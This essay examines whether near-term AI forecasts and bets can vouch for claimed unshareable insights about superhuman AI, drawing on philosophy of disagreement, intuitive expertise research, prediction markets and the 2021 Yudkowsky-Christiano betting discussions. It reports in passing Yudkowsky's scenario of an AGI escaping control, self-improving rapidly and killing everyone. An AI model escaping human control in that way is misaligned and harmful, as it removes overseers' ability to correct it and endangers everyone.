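# Testing claims of unshareable insight about AI through near-term predictions and bets

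## What it means to claim an insight about AI that cannot be shared

People who study advanced AI disagree about whether it will end in catastrophe. The dispute is mostly about *superhuman systems*, meaning AIs that outperform the best humans at nearly all mental work (many writers say "superintelligence"). Some participants expect such systems to kill everyone, while others expect them to be manageable or a very long way off. They conduct much of the argument through papers, data and replies. But some eventually say that what really convinces them is hard to put into words, and that a listener would need the right kind of practice to see it.

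An outsider can't inspect the deciding reason, and there is no superhuman system to examine. She also can't simply dismiss the claim, because people sometimes know things they can't explain. One proposal is to ask the person for forecasts or bets about the AI systems of the next few years, and see whether they are more accurate than those of people who lack the supposed insight. But an insight about superhuman systems might imply nothing about present ones, and most of the controversy over such tests is about this objection.

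### Unshareable insight, secrecy and assertion

An *unshareable insight* is a judgement that its holder thinks well founded but cannot convey through argument or data. A trained intuition is the typical case. The term does not imply that the judgement is sound, since someone can sincerely claim such an insight and be wrong. The holder may also find the words to share it later.

Having an insight that cannot be shared is different from keeping a secret. Someone keeping a secret could explain it in a sentence, whereas someone with an unshareable insight has tried to explain it and has not been understood. A series of typed conversations in 2021 between Richard Ngo, then an AI researcher at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates secrecy. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that superhuman AI will by default be lethal. When they discussed which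 surprising breakthrough might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability), Yudkowsky said that anyone who sincerely believed they knew should "shut up about it" and tell only a few carefully selected people. Ngo later asked him for the probability that some unforeseen development would save humanity. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't find such numbers helpful and would probably not publish one if he had it, though he said it was below 10%.

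A person who claims an insight about AI says where it came from, such as years of working with a certain kind of theory or watching many technologies reach the market. That account may be wrong, but an outsider can ask about it. A person who merely asserts that AI will kill everyone, or that it won't, gives no such account.

Philosophers met this problem well before the AI dispute. Peter van Inwagen believes that free will is incompatible with determinism. David Lewis, whom he considered a formidably able philosopher, believed the opposite and had understood every argument van Inwagen could offer. In an essay of the 1990s, van Inwagen's best guess at what entitled him to go on disagreeing was that he had some philosophical insight that Lewis lacked. He called it "incommunicable", since he had done everything he could to communicate it. He returned to the case in a chapter of Feldman and Warfield's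 *Disagreement* (2010), where he separates public evidence, such as the kind presented in a courtroom or a laboratory report, from evidence that one person cannot pass on to another. For example, he sometimes knows that his wife is angry when nobody else does, and can't say how he knows. Mathematicians are often certain of a theorem before they can prove it, and since they often do find the proof, they presumably had some evidence beforehand. A neural quirk might likewise have let van Inwagen see an entailment that Lewis missed, but he finds this hard to believe in the end because he holds many contested philosophical views. Either one quirk makes him right about all of them, which starts to look like a claim to a superior brain, or a separate lucky quirk supports each view, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

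Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, used the term *tacit knowledge* for a more everyday phenomenon, that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) is riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to tip to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright. Polanyi showed that, for a given angle of imbalance, riders make the curvature of the turn inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and memorising it won't stop a beginner from falling. He thought that science depends on skills of the same kind. A medical student who first looks at chest X-rays sees little besides the shadows of the ribs and heart, but after some weeks beside an experienced radiologist, the student starts to see the lungs and their diseases. People can therefore pass on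 tacit knowledge through apprenticeship, but that is little help to someone who has to decide this year whom to believe.

Anybody can test the cyclist's ability by watching whether she stays up, but the free-will debate will have no such test. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*, called van Inwagen's stance a clear case of bias and said he should admit that his case is weak and be much less certain. One reader replied that the situation is symmetrical, so Lewis could equally have been warned against disagreeing with van Inwagen. I think this symmetry is the main problem with a bare claim of insight, since the other side can always make the same claim.

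### The claim in the AI dispute

The 2021 conversation contains the fullest example. Yudkowsky's case for catastrophe relies on *expected utility*, the idea that a capable agent weighs possible outcomes by how much it wants them and how likely they are, and on *consequentialism*, by which he means choosing actions for where they lead. He thinks these simple structures appear in nearly anything that solves hard problems. Ngo asked why he should trust such abstractions so far. Yudkowsky answered that to hold the concept of utility as he holds it, Ngo "would have to do homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe." He did suggest one exercise, which was to take an agent whose choices supposedly don't fit expected utility, find a series of trades that it would accept but that would drain its money, and repeat this a few dozen times with different agents.

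About half an hour later he was more pessimistic. He felt that the typical person in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do good using evidence and calculation, and that funds much work on AI risk) had never found a simple structure and then applied it correctly to cases where its relevance isn't obvious. He thought much of his own knowledge came from being able to do this, so trying to convey the real source of that knowledge "feels doomed". He had considered plainer language, such as "navigating a path through time" instead of "consequentialism", but thought something is lost without the technical concept. He also recognized that he might sound like someone who blames capitalism for everything, using a theory that fits any case because it never rules anything out.

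A deep generalisation and an empty one can both fit every example anyone raises, so an outsider who can't use the theory has trouble telling which one she is hearing.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, backed Yudkowsky in the comments on the published conversation. He wrote that some theories make nontrivial predictions about many new kinds of case, and that these theories share a pattern people can learn to recognise. He relied on this pattern heavily and thought that many people had never noticed it. He apologised for knowing no fast and effective way to make it visible, and acknowledged how frustrating that was to hear. He suggested studying some physics and economics, then looking for applications of the ideas that look nothing like the textbook ones. Polanyi's radiology student learned in much the same way. Ngo replied that he had a reasonable outline of the concept by then,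 but still couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky found it more compelling because he understood it better or because he had different intuitions about how far to trust abstractions.

Sceptics can also claim an insight they can't share. Suppose someone has spent twenty years installing software in hospitals and has watched impressive demonstrations turn into slow, partial, expensive rollouts. When she hears that AI will transform the world within a few years, she feels sure that it won't. If asked why, she mentions procurement rules, liability, and staff who keep a paper copy just in case. Each of these objections has an answer, but her confidence really rests on a feel for how technology gets adopted, which a listener who has never been through a rollout doesn't have.

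Behind these claims stand some broad positions about how AI will develop:

- The *gradualist view* holds that AI's effects will grow along fairly smooth trends up to and through the arrival of very powerful systems. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is its best-known defender; in the 2021 conversation Ngo cites his argument that AI will make substantial progress before any runaway self-improvement begins. A gradualist can still be very worried.
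- The *discontinuity view* holds that a sharp break comes at some level of capability, so that earlier trends say little about what follows. Yudkowsky holds a version of it: a sufficiently smart AGI that escapes control will improve itself very rapidly, or "FOOM", in the slang of the debate.
- The *sceptical view* holds that catastrophe is unlikely, because superhuman systems are remote, or because people will keep control of them, or because the world absorbs new technology slowly.

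### Goldman's eclipse

According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a listener who faces conflicting experts can try to settle the issue herself or try to judge the experts. The paper describes the first option as extremely unpromising because the experts' training, by definition, gives them a large advantage over her. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who set out the problem in 2001, chose the second option and reviewed the kinds of evidence a novice might use.

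Several of them give the novice little help here. She can listen to the arguments, but an unshareable insight is what the arguments leave out. She can count how many other experts agree, but Goldman shows that their number may add nothing. Suppose that a guru's follower is just as likely to adopt the guru's opinion when it is false as when it is true. Then the follower's agreement gives the novice no further reason to believe it, and neither does the agreement of a thousand such followers. An outsider who counts experts in the AI dispute therefore has to ask how many of them got their view from the same few essays. The novice can also look for interests that might bias an expert's judgement. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, by Friedberg and colleagues (1999), in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with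 drug-company sponsors. Such interests are a useful warning sign when only one side has something to gain, but less useful when both do.

Goldman thought that the best evidence might be past success. He argued that a novice can check answers in a subject she doesn't understand, because whether a statement is beyond her depends on when she considers it. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. If someone keeps making such predictions and they keep coming true, the novice can infer that this person has some special way of knowing, even if she has no idea what it is and has learned no astronomy. The evidence is stronger when a question has many possible answers, since a doctor who picks the right medicine out of thousands is unlikely to have been lucky.

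Goldman acknowledges that this argument has limits. A juror can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right, and for many disputes nobody has kept the record. But the argument lets someone with an unshareable insight support her claim without explaining the insight, by making statements that other people can check later.

Unlike the astronomer's eclipse prediction, the prediction of human extinction can't be confirmed after it comes true, because nobody will be alive to confirm it. The outsider therefore needs *near-term predictions*, which are statements about AI that can be checked within a few years, before any superhuman system exists. But near-term AI and superhuman AI are much less clearly the same subject than past and future eclipses are. Ngo and Yudkowsky also argued at length over whether a deep theory has to make advance predictions at all.

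### Forecasts, odds, likelihood ratios and calibration

A *forecast* is a statement about the future with a probability attached. To score it, people need *resolution criteria*, which are rules set in advance for judging whether the statement is true or false. Suppose the question is whether an AI system will run a small online shop at a profit for six months, without human help, before the end of next year. The criteria would have to specify who checks the accounts and whether resetting a password counts as human help.

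Suppose Gita, a gradualist, gives this an 80% chance, and Dan, who holds the discontinuity view, gives it 40%. (The numbers are invented, and neither view requires them.) *Odds* express the same thing as a ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it doesn't. Gita's odds are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, and Dan's are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Odds suit betting because they show how much each person should be willing to stake against the other.

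Now the year ends and the shop has made its profit. The *likelihood ratio* says how much more probable this outcome was on one view than on the other:

0.80 / 0.40 = 2

The outcome favours Gita by a factor of two. If the shop had failed, the ratio would have been 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 in Dan's favour. An outsider who accepts that the forecasts follow from the two views should multiply her odds by the ratio. If she began at even odds, she ends at 2 to 1 for Gita's view after a success, or 3 to 1 for Dan's after a failure. If Gita and Dan had both said 80%, the ratio would have been 1 whether the shop succeeded or failed, and the outsider would have learned nothing about which of them to believe, however much their views of the following decade differed.

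*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. One shop can't show whether Gita is well calibrated. But if she makes fifty forecasts at 80% and about forty come true, she is well calibrated at that probability. A set of predictions that can be scored this way is a *track record*.

This arithmetic doesn't require a theory. When Ngo pressed him on the lack of successful advance predictions, Yudkowsky himself pointed out that political superforecasters, the people with the best results in forecasting tournaments, keep making well-calibrated predictions about very murky matters, often without a clearly stated theory. We know this about superforecasters because someone scored their predictions.

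## How checked forecasts could vouch for an insight nobody else can inspect

Superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting elections, wars and treaties. Suppose someone who claims an unshareable insight about superhuman systems built an equally good record of predicting how AI develops over the next few years. An outsider could use that record in two ways, which depend on different assumptions.

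### The direct route and the indirect route

On the *direct route*, the view itself implies something about the near future. The woman who spent twenty years installing software in hospitals thinks institutions absorb new technology slowly. If she is right, they should also absorb it slowly over the next two years, so she can forecast that by a certain date fewer than one hospital in ten will let AI write discharge letters without a doctor's signature. If half of them do, her view of the following decades also loses support.

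This works only if her view gives the near-term result a different probability than her rivals do, and if the part of her view that produced the forecast also produces the distant claim. She may be right about hospital procurement and still be wrong about superhuman systems, because a system that outperforms everyone on the staff might not wait for procurement. The problem is worse for Dan, who expects a sharp break at a level of capability that AI hasn't reached. His view may imply nothing about whether an AI can run an online shop next year, in which case his 40% forecast didn't come from that view.

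On the *indirect route*, the subject of the near-term questions hardly matters. The outsider takes success as evidence that the person has reliable judgement, and trusts the distant claim on that basis. Goldman's novice reasons the same way about eclipses. The outsider has to believe that the record reflects skill rather than luck, and that the same skill produced the distant claim. But someone might forecast test scores by extending a line on a graph, and expect catastrophe because of a theory about goal-directed agents. Even if those forecasts were always right, they wouldn't support the theory. The outsider also has to believe that the skill will still work when the subject changes from present systems to superhuman ones.

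Suppose, for illustration, that a good record makes the outsider 95% sure that a forecaster is skilled at near-term AI questions, and that she thinks there is a 30% chance that such a skill extends to superhuman systems. Then the chance that the forecaster has the skill she cares about is 0.95 × 0.30, or about 29%. A hundred more good forecasts could raise this to 30% at most, so she would learn more from evidence about whether such skills extend that far.

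### When intuition deserves trust

Psychologists have studied people who judge well and can't say how. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't describe how they knew, so they couldn't share their insight, but the blood tests could confirm it. By taking them through particular cases, the researchers drew out a set of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

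*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) is by two psychologists who expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition but found that they mostly agreed. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying expert intuition that works, while Daniel Kahneman had spent his showing how often intuition fails. The paper gives an example from Kahneman's time as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, when he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt certain.

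Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as recognition: something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory, and the answer comes to mind without step-by-step reasoning. Such a judgement deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses and fire commanders meet both conditions. Stock pickers fail the first, because any useful public cue would already be in the price. Without the chance to learn, they write, a valid intuition could only be a lucky accident or magic. An expert's confidence is a poor guide, since people can't tell by introspection whether an intuition came from skill.

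By this standard, nobody has a trained intuition about superhuman systems. No such system exists yet, so nobody has judged one and then learned whether they were right. The closest case in the article is a crew of firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose heat shielding is unexpectedly damaged. They have fought many fires, but they could not have learned from any of them how this building will behave.

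A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that he trained his intuition on something else. The exercise he offered Ngo gives quick, clear feedback, because you can check whether the series of trades drains the agent's money. Wentworth's physics and economics problems also have answers. Practicing on such problems may well build a real skill with abstractions, but it can't show that a superhuman AI will be the kind of thing those abstractions describe, which is what Ngo doubted. The hospital installer is in the same position, because all her feedback came from software that needed people to run it.

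Kahneman and Klein use the term *fractionated expertise* for skill that covers only some of the tasks in a profession, and they think it is the norm. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters do better with temperature than with hail. Both experts and observers have trouble seeing where the skill ends. Kahneman was especially interested in professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, but only late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on long-term ones. Their short-term successes make them overconfident about the long term. Someone with a run of good two-year AI forecasts would be in much the same situation, and so would the people who trust her.

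### Whether forecasting skill carries over

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has done much of the research on how far forecasting skill extends. The results suggest that skill in one subject tends to carry over to others, but that skill at short-range forecasting carries over less well to long-range forecasting.

Good forecasters tend to stay good. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.70 between people's accuracy in one season of a forecasting tournament and in the next (1 would be a perfect match). *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) cites work by Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and others on people who forecast accurately in many domains. So someone who does well on AI questions is probably not just lucky, and might do well on questions about trade policy too.

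But the claim about superhuman systems is a single forecast, and a forecaster's record predicts the accuracy of one forecast much less well than their average accuracy over a season. In the tournament data, past accuracy had a correlation of only 0.13 with the accuracy of individual forecasts. Much of the difference comes from chance in the events themselves, since even when 80% is the right probability, the event fails to happen one time in five and the forecast scores badly.

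The evidence on long-range forecasts comes from a fifteen-year study that Tetlock published in 2005. According to Kahneman and Klein, it showed that highly educated and experienced experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. They attribute this to the unpredictability of political events rather than to failings in the experts. They argue that the twentieth century would have gone very differently, in ways nobody could have predicted, if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

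Someone who expects catastrophe can object that she is predicting what a technology will do, not the course of history. Yudkowsky has argued that people can sometimes predict what a technology will lead to, even though they can rarely predict when it will arrive. An engineer can know that an overloaded bridge will fall without knowing who will overload it. Tetlock's result is weaker evidence against such a claim, but a record of dated forecasts is also weaker evidence for it, because that record comes from questions about when things happen.

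One survey offers weak evidence about AI in particular. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked participants about computer systems with subjective experience and had them guess how the other participants would answer. Four of about 50 correlations between guessing skill and participants' own views were statistically significant, though chance alone would produce two or three. The better guessers tended to expect digital minds to multiply faster. However, the skill score came from only two questions, and it measured how well participants predicted their colleagues' opinions rather than what machines will do.

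### How many questions it takes

This kind of evidence can be measured in *bits of credit*, where the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. One bit means that one forecaster gave the outcome that occurred twice the probability the other did. Bits from independent questions can be added together.

Suppose a woman with an insight says 80% on every question in a series, and her rival says 60%. Suppose also that she is right, so the events do happen 80% of the time. Whenever an event happens, she gains log₂(0.80 / 0.60), or about 0.415 bits. Whenever it doesn't, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.40 and she loses one bit. Her average gain per question is:

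0.8 × 0.415 − 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.13 bits

Moving an outsider from even odds to 20 to 1 in the forecaster's favour takes log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits of evidence, which requires about 33 questions.

Even after 33 questions, she has only about an even chance of having reached 20 to 1, and about one chance in nine of being behind her rival. People with no insight can also reach 20 to 1 by luck. If 150 of them said 80% on questions where 60% was correct, about one would do so. The number of questions needed depends heavily on how far apart the forecasts are. She would need only four if her rival had said 20%, but about 430 if he had said 75%.

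All these figures assume that the questions are independent, and AI questions usually aren't. Scores on tests of coding, mathematics and translation may all depend on whether the next generation of models is much better than the last, and a single new technique or chip shortage can affect them all. Suppose the 33 questions form eleven groups of three, and the questions in each group always come out the same way. Then she has only eleven pieces of evidence, worth about 1.5 bits on average, which takes the outsider to less than 3 to 1. If AI produces three or four separate surprises a year, 33 independent questions would take about a decade to accumulate.

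*Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990) describes the betting record of Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unusual theory of long-term weather cycles that academic meteorologists ignored. In June 1988 he began betting on the weather with the bookmaker William Hill, which used odds from the British weather service. Over one six-month period he made about 25 bets a month and won 80% of them. Hanson put the probability of doing this by chance between one in 200 and one in 10²⁰, depending on how independent the bets were, since one warm month might win him many bets at once.

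### Hanson's idea futures

Hanson thought Corbyn had earned a hearing, but the weather service refused to make even token bets against him. As a remedy, Hanson proposed a betting market on disputed scientific questions, which he called *idea futures*. It had a precedent from around 1651, when chemical physicians whom the medical schools had shut out offered the schools a wager. The two sides would divide several hundred sick poor people by lot, each treat half, and compare the number of funerals, for a stake of 300 florins.

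In Hanson's version, someone writes down a precise claim and names a judge and a judging date. A bank sells a pair of coupons for a dollar, one worth a dollar if the claim proves true and the other worth a dollar if it proves false. The bank takes no risk, because exactly one of them will pay. People then trade the coupons. If the "true" coupon sells for 23 cents, the market probability of the claim is about 23%, and anyone who thinks that is too low can buy.

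A buyer in a betting market doesn't have to explain her reasoning, so Hanson hoped such markets would bring in the insights of inarticulate people and those without doctorates. *Idea Futures*, his version of the proposal for the futurist magazine *Extropy*, describes a fictional student who has a correct idea in physics but presents it messily. His professor finds three irrelevant errors on the first page and turns him away. The student opens a market on his idea and, after many years, makes $700,000.

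The same article includes AI among the subjects readers might want to bet on. According to the article, markets have trouble with claims that take a long time or a lot of money to settle, may never be settled, provoke strong feelings, have lopsided odds, or attract few traders. A claim about what superhuman systems will do has most of these features.

Gambling laws stopped Hanson from opening a real-money market to the public. In 1994 a group in Calgary built a web version with play money, which had more than 600 members by April 1995, according to Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures*. In June 1996 Hanson wrote on his idea futures web page that there were over 1,500 players and 200 questions, and that the odds were often too optimistic. *The Real Power of Artificial Markets*, a 2001 letter in *Science*, reported that prices on the site, by then called the Foresight Exchange, strongly correlated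 with how often the events happened. It also mentioned a price of 0.77 on the Higgs boson being discovered by 2005. Physicists didn't announce the discovery until 2012, but one such miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, since even if prices are well calibrated, events priced at 0.77 will fail to happen almost a quarter of the time.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, ran a small real-money market for its senior members. Its *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) gives odds of 52–55% that the first intelligence in a computer would be an *upload*, a copy made by reading the structure of a particular brain. Today's AI systems learn from data instead of copying a brain, so those odds look poor, though a judge would still have to decide what counts as an intelligence. Another claim, at 25–50%, was that the world economy would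 double between 2025 and 2030, and bets on it from 2000 are still unsettled.

Hanson's idea worked more easily for questions that somebody was about to settle anyway. Marginal Revolution's *gambling can save science* (2015) describes a market that predicts which psychology papers will fail when other researchers repeat the experiments. The Stockholm economists who set it up got the idea from Hanson's paper.

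### The least impressive feat

In 2017 Yudkowsky described a conference panel where most of the prominent AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He had asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI would not manage in the next two years. After a silence, two panellists answered tentatively. One said that a robot wouldn't be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other was confident that AI systems, which then scored 50–60% on Winograd schemas, wouldn't reach 80 or 90%.

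Yudkowsky proposed a direct-route test for people who think AGI is remote. He argued that anyone who understands the field well enough to rule things out for ten years should have much weaker predictions ready about the next two. But this doesn't quite follow. Suppose someone thinks AGI needs twenty separate feats and gives each a 70% chance of arriving within ten years. If the feats are independent, the chance of getting all twenty is below 0.1%, so she can be very confident that AGI won't arrive in that time without being confident that any particular feat won't. Her reply is weaker to the extent that progress in AI comes all at once, because the feats would tend to arrive together.

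A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy, but if the last word is "small", it means the suitcase. Guessing gets half of them right. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports scores of 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% in November 2019. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that the panellist's forecast had about a year left to run, so it held, and systems passed the threshold roughly a year after the deadline.

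The reported scores differ by source. Yudkowsky mentioned a system that reached about 70% within months of the panel. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original 285 examples to 2018, with a score of 57.1%. A bet on the panellist's answer would have needed to specify which set of sentences would be used to settle it.

Researchers had chosen Winograd schemas because solving them seemed to require common sense. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, who helped create the challenge, that engineers would find clever tricks for it without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis, conclude that he was right and that success on the schemas doesn't show common-sense reasoning. So a sceptic who lost a bet on them could reasonably say that the result didn't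 refute her view about common sense. If she had won, a believer in rapid progress could have made a similar excuse.

### Public lists and question sets

Before OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, users of the forum LessWrong asked each other Yudkowsky's question in *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*, and many gave probabilities with their answers. One was about 90% confident that GPT-4 would play an unfamiliar board game worse than an average human beginner. Others gave a 65% chance that it would fail to reverse short strings of text, and a 90% chance that it would not correctly give the current date.

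The thread left a public list of expectations, but it had no judge and few common rules. One contributor proposed telling a model that "mouse" means "world" and then asking whether a mouse or a rat is bigger. Another tried this on GPT-3, the previous model, and it answered "mouse" twice in fifteen attempts. Nobody had set a pass mark, so it was unclear whether this meant GPT-3 could do the task. The date question has a similar flaw, because a company can give the model the date along with the user's question.

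People's sense of what is unimpressive was also a poor guide to what is hard for language models. *gpt-4 prediction*, an essay on what to expect from the model, points out that GPT-3 needed more scale to learn fairly simple arithmetic than to translate skilfully between many languages. Its author had been tempted to answer the forum's question with Morse code, which no earlier GPT could handle. Someone could lose a bet on Morse code and still be right about everything that matters to the larger dispute.

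The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini later built a set of questions about what GPT-4 can do. Players state how likely GPT-4 is to succeed at each task, see the result, and get a report on their calibration. This gives them the rapid, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for. But players learn to judge a model that already exists, so a high score shows familiarity with GPT-4 and is weak evidence of foresight.

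Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which score probabilities posted by many people, come closer to providing the record that the indirect route needs because they have fixed criteria and long lists of questions. But their best-known questions about AGI were still open in 2026. One of them requires a single system that can both handle language tasks and play a video game. A forecaster said he had mainly doubted that anybody would bother to combine these abilities, so his expected date of 2034 mostly reflected a guess about what laboratories would find interesting. He moved the date to 2026 when DeepMind released Gato, which did something similar.

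Comparing two views requires questions on which their holders give clearly different probabilities. Yudkowsky and Christiano, who disagreed mainly about whether AI would advance gradually or abruptly, had trouble finding such questions and ended up with one bet, on a mathematics olympiad.

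## The 2021 search for a bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano

The olympiad bet came out of two months of discussion in which Christiano repeatedly offered bets but the two men repeatedly failed to write one. The argument started with *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay Christiano published in 2018. *Takeoff* means the passage from AI that roughly matches people to AI that far exceeds them. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubled within a single year. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a hostile running commentary on the essay in a group chat. He expected output to grow by about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds.

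Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the commentary together with the conversation that followed it. Yudkowsky had written that people who accept such essays get "caught flatfooted" by breakthroughs like GPT-3 and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016. Christiano took this as a claim that Yudkowsky's predictions were better than his own. He thought Yudkowsky's view, so far as it implied anything about 2015–2020, had been more wrong than right, and he offered to bet about 2025.

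### Why money didn't separate the two views

Christiano's preferred measure was money. He argued that if a system could end the world out of nowhere, then products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear out of nowhere too. Yudkowsky disagreed because he thought regulation could keep revenue modest and steady even if the end came suddenly. In his view, a company might have AI good enough for a true self-driving car and still wait years for permission to sell one, but an AI that could kill everyone wouldn't need permission.

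They tried the idea on Codex, OpenAI's new model for writing code. Christiano guessed that its income would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt forward in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He might be willing to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's curve. But Christiano didn't expect to be more surprised than Yudkowsky if Codex failed to make money. Only big upward jumps would surprise him, so he wanted to bet on whether income would be above or below some figure. They then considered betting on whether income would rise smoothly or in jumps, but each found a reason this might be unfair to Yudkowsky. Programmers might adopt the tool slowly even if its abilities jumped, and competition might keep sellers' income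 well below the value of the product.

They also discussed a bet on fast economic growth, but Yudkowsky could have won it only when the world was about to end.

Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works on forecasting AI, resumed the search a week later. This time they also looked at past advances. Christiano calculated how far ahead of the earlier trend DeepMind's Go programs had been. He first estimated about six years, then revised this to "probably 10 years ahead". He agreed that this was a lot, but it didn't change his mind about takeoff. Few people had worked on Go before DeepMind did, and he expected big jumps in neglected fields and small ones where many companies compete. Yudkowsky thought that important inventions often come from neglected corners of large fields, and that the AI that ends the world could be one of them.

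They had more success listing developments that would favour Christiano's view. Yudkowsky said an observer should start to lean that way once spending on a single AGI project passed $50 billion. He thought spending of $10 trillion might be 20 times more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, which would be about 4.3 bits of evidence. They found it harder to identify early signs that would favour Yudkowsky's view. Christiano suggested AI that looks very capable but adds little value, or an AI industry that stays small. However, Yudkowsky's view allowed for a small industry without predicting one.

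### Christiano's open offer and Yudkowsky's replies

When the first transcript appeared in November, Christiano wrote underneath it that he stood ready to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology. Yudkowsky could choose the topic. In case that didn't help, Christiano listed areas where he expected to do better:

- scores on AI benchmarks in one, two and five years, and performance on practical tasks such as translation, warehouse robotics and driving
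- total investment in AI research, and the market value of AI and hardware companies
- how much new research papers improve on the previous best result
- the size and cost of the largest models, and which technical approaches win
- progress outside AI, for instance in solar power, fusion and biotechnology.

Christiano expected most of the disagreements to be about *trend breaks*, years when some measure moves much faster than its history suggests. He gave these lower probabilities than he thought Yudkowsky did. He proposed, as one format, taking ten quantities and counting how many had a year with four times more change than any year before. He said he would take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if Yudkowsky's forecasts turned out about as good as his own where they differed.

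Yudkowsky replied that the two stories begin the same way. In his, business continues as usual until the world suddenly starts to end, while in Christiano's, smooth growth continues until it ends the world smoothly. Both men knew the research on superforecasters, so for the next few years both would extrapolate any straight-line trend they had. In the September chat, Yudkowsky had already said that if Christiano's method was to extrapolate trends, he could get the same forecast by asking a superforecaster. He also thought Christiano could publish his own view of the next five years and, if it proved accurate, earn the credit whether or not anyone had bet against him.

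Christiano answered that his forecasts were mostly boring and that most of the disagreements he expected were modest. Suppose he gives some startling event a 5% chance and Yudkowsky gives it 20%. If none of five such events happens, Christiano gains

5 × log₂(0.95 / 0.80) ≈ 1.2 bits

If only Christiano has published probabilities, nobody can calculate how strongly the outcomes favour one forecaster over the other. He asked what he should conclude about Yudkowsky if two events out of twenty came true. The answer depends on Yudkowsky's probabilities. If Yudkowsky had given each event 20%, the result would favour Christiano by about 1.4 to 1, but if he had given each 10%, it would favour Yudkowsky. A forecaster who publishes alone can show that he is well calibrated, but not that he is better than someone who has published nothing.

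A forecast can still count against the person who made it, even if nobody bets against it. In September Christiano had predicted that the chip maker Nvidia would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI, because competitors would erode its high prices. Yudkowsky didn't bet against this, but said that readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market. Nvidia has since become one of the most valuable companies in the world, so the forecast looks poor, though the two never agreed on when to judge it or which companies to compare with Nvidia.

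Cotra had proposed a more practical bet on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, or on six benchmarks if one was too chancy. Yudkowsky first wanted to know that Christiano's forecast would differ from his own default. He pointed out that in 2015 he couldn't have named Go as the trend about to break, so he would have had to bet on a portfolio of trends. Christiano said that any way of counting upward breaks would do. A portfolio bet suits Yudkowsky's position well, since someone who can't predict which trends will break can still predict that about three in ten will. But nobody wrote down the ten trends, and Yudkowsky didn't give a number. He said he had decided not to spend his energy learning to beat superforecasters in particular fields just to prove a point.

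### Translation and romantic chatbots

One exchange in the comments came close to a bet. Christiano had said that almost all AI profits would come from areas that had been nearly as profitable shortly before. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be especially surprised if machine translation or romantic chatbots suddenly became good enough for new uses, but he wasn't sure this would show up as a jump in profits.

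Christiano said they needed something more exact than "wouldn't be especially surprised" to find a disagreement, and he gave figures. He guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year, and that in a typical year this would grow closer to twofold than tenfold. He also said he'd be pretty surprised if romantic chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion.

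Yudkowsky's impression was that chatbots would reach $1 billion before AI could drive freely on the roads. This was nearly a bet about which would come first, but he worried that chatbots in China might already have passed $1 billion, and that existing self-driving technology might earn $10 billion in some restricted setting, such as a new city built around it, without progress towards driving everywhere. He asked whether Christiano also expected the number of machine translation users to grow gradually. Christiano replied that he expected a similar pattern but that "users" would be even harder to define than revenue. For self-driving, he suggested using the revenue of robot taxi services or self-driving trucks. Yudkowsky didn't offer a probability on that.

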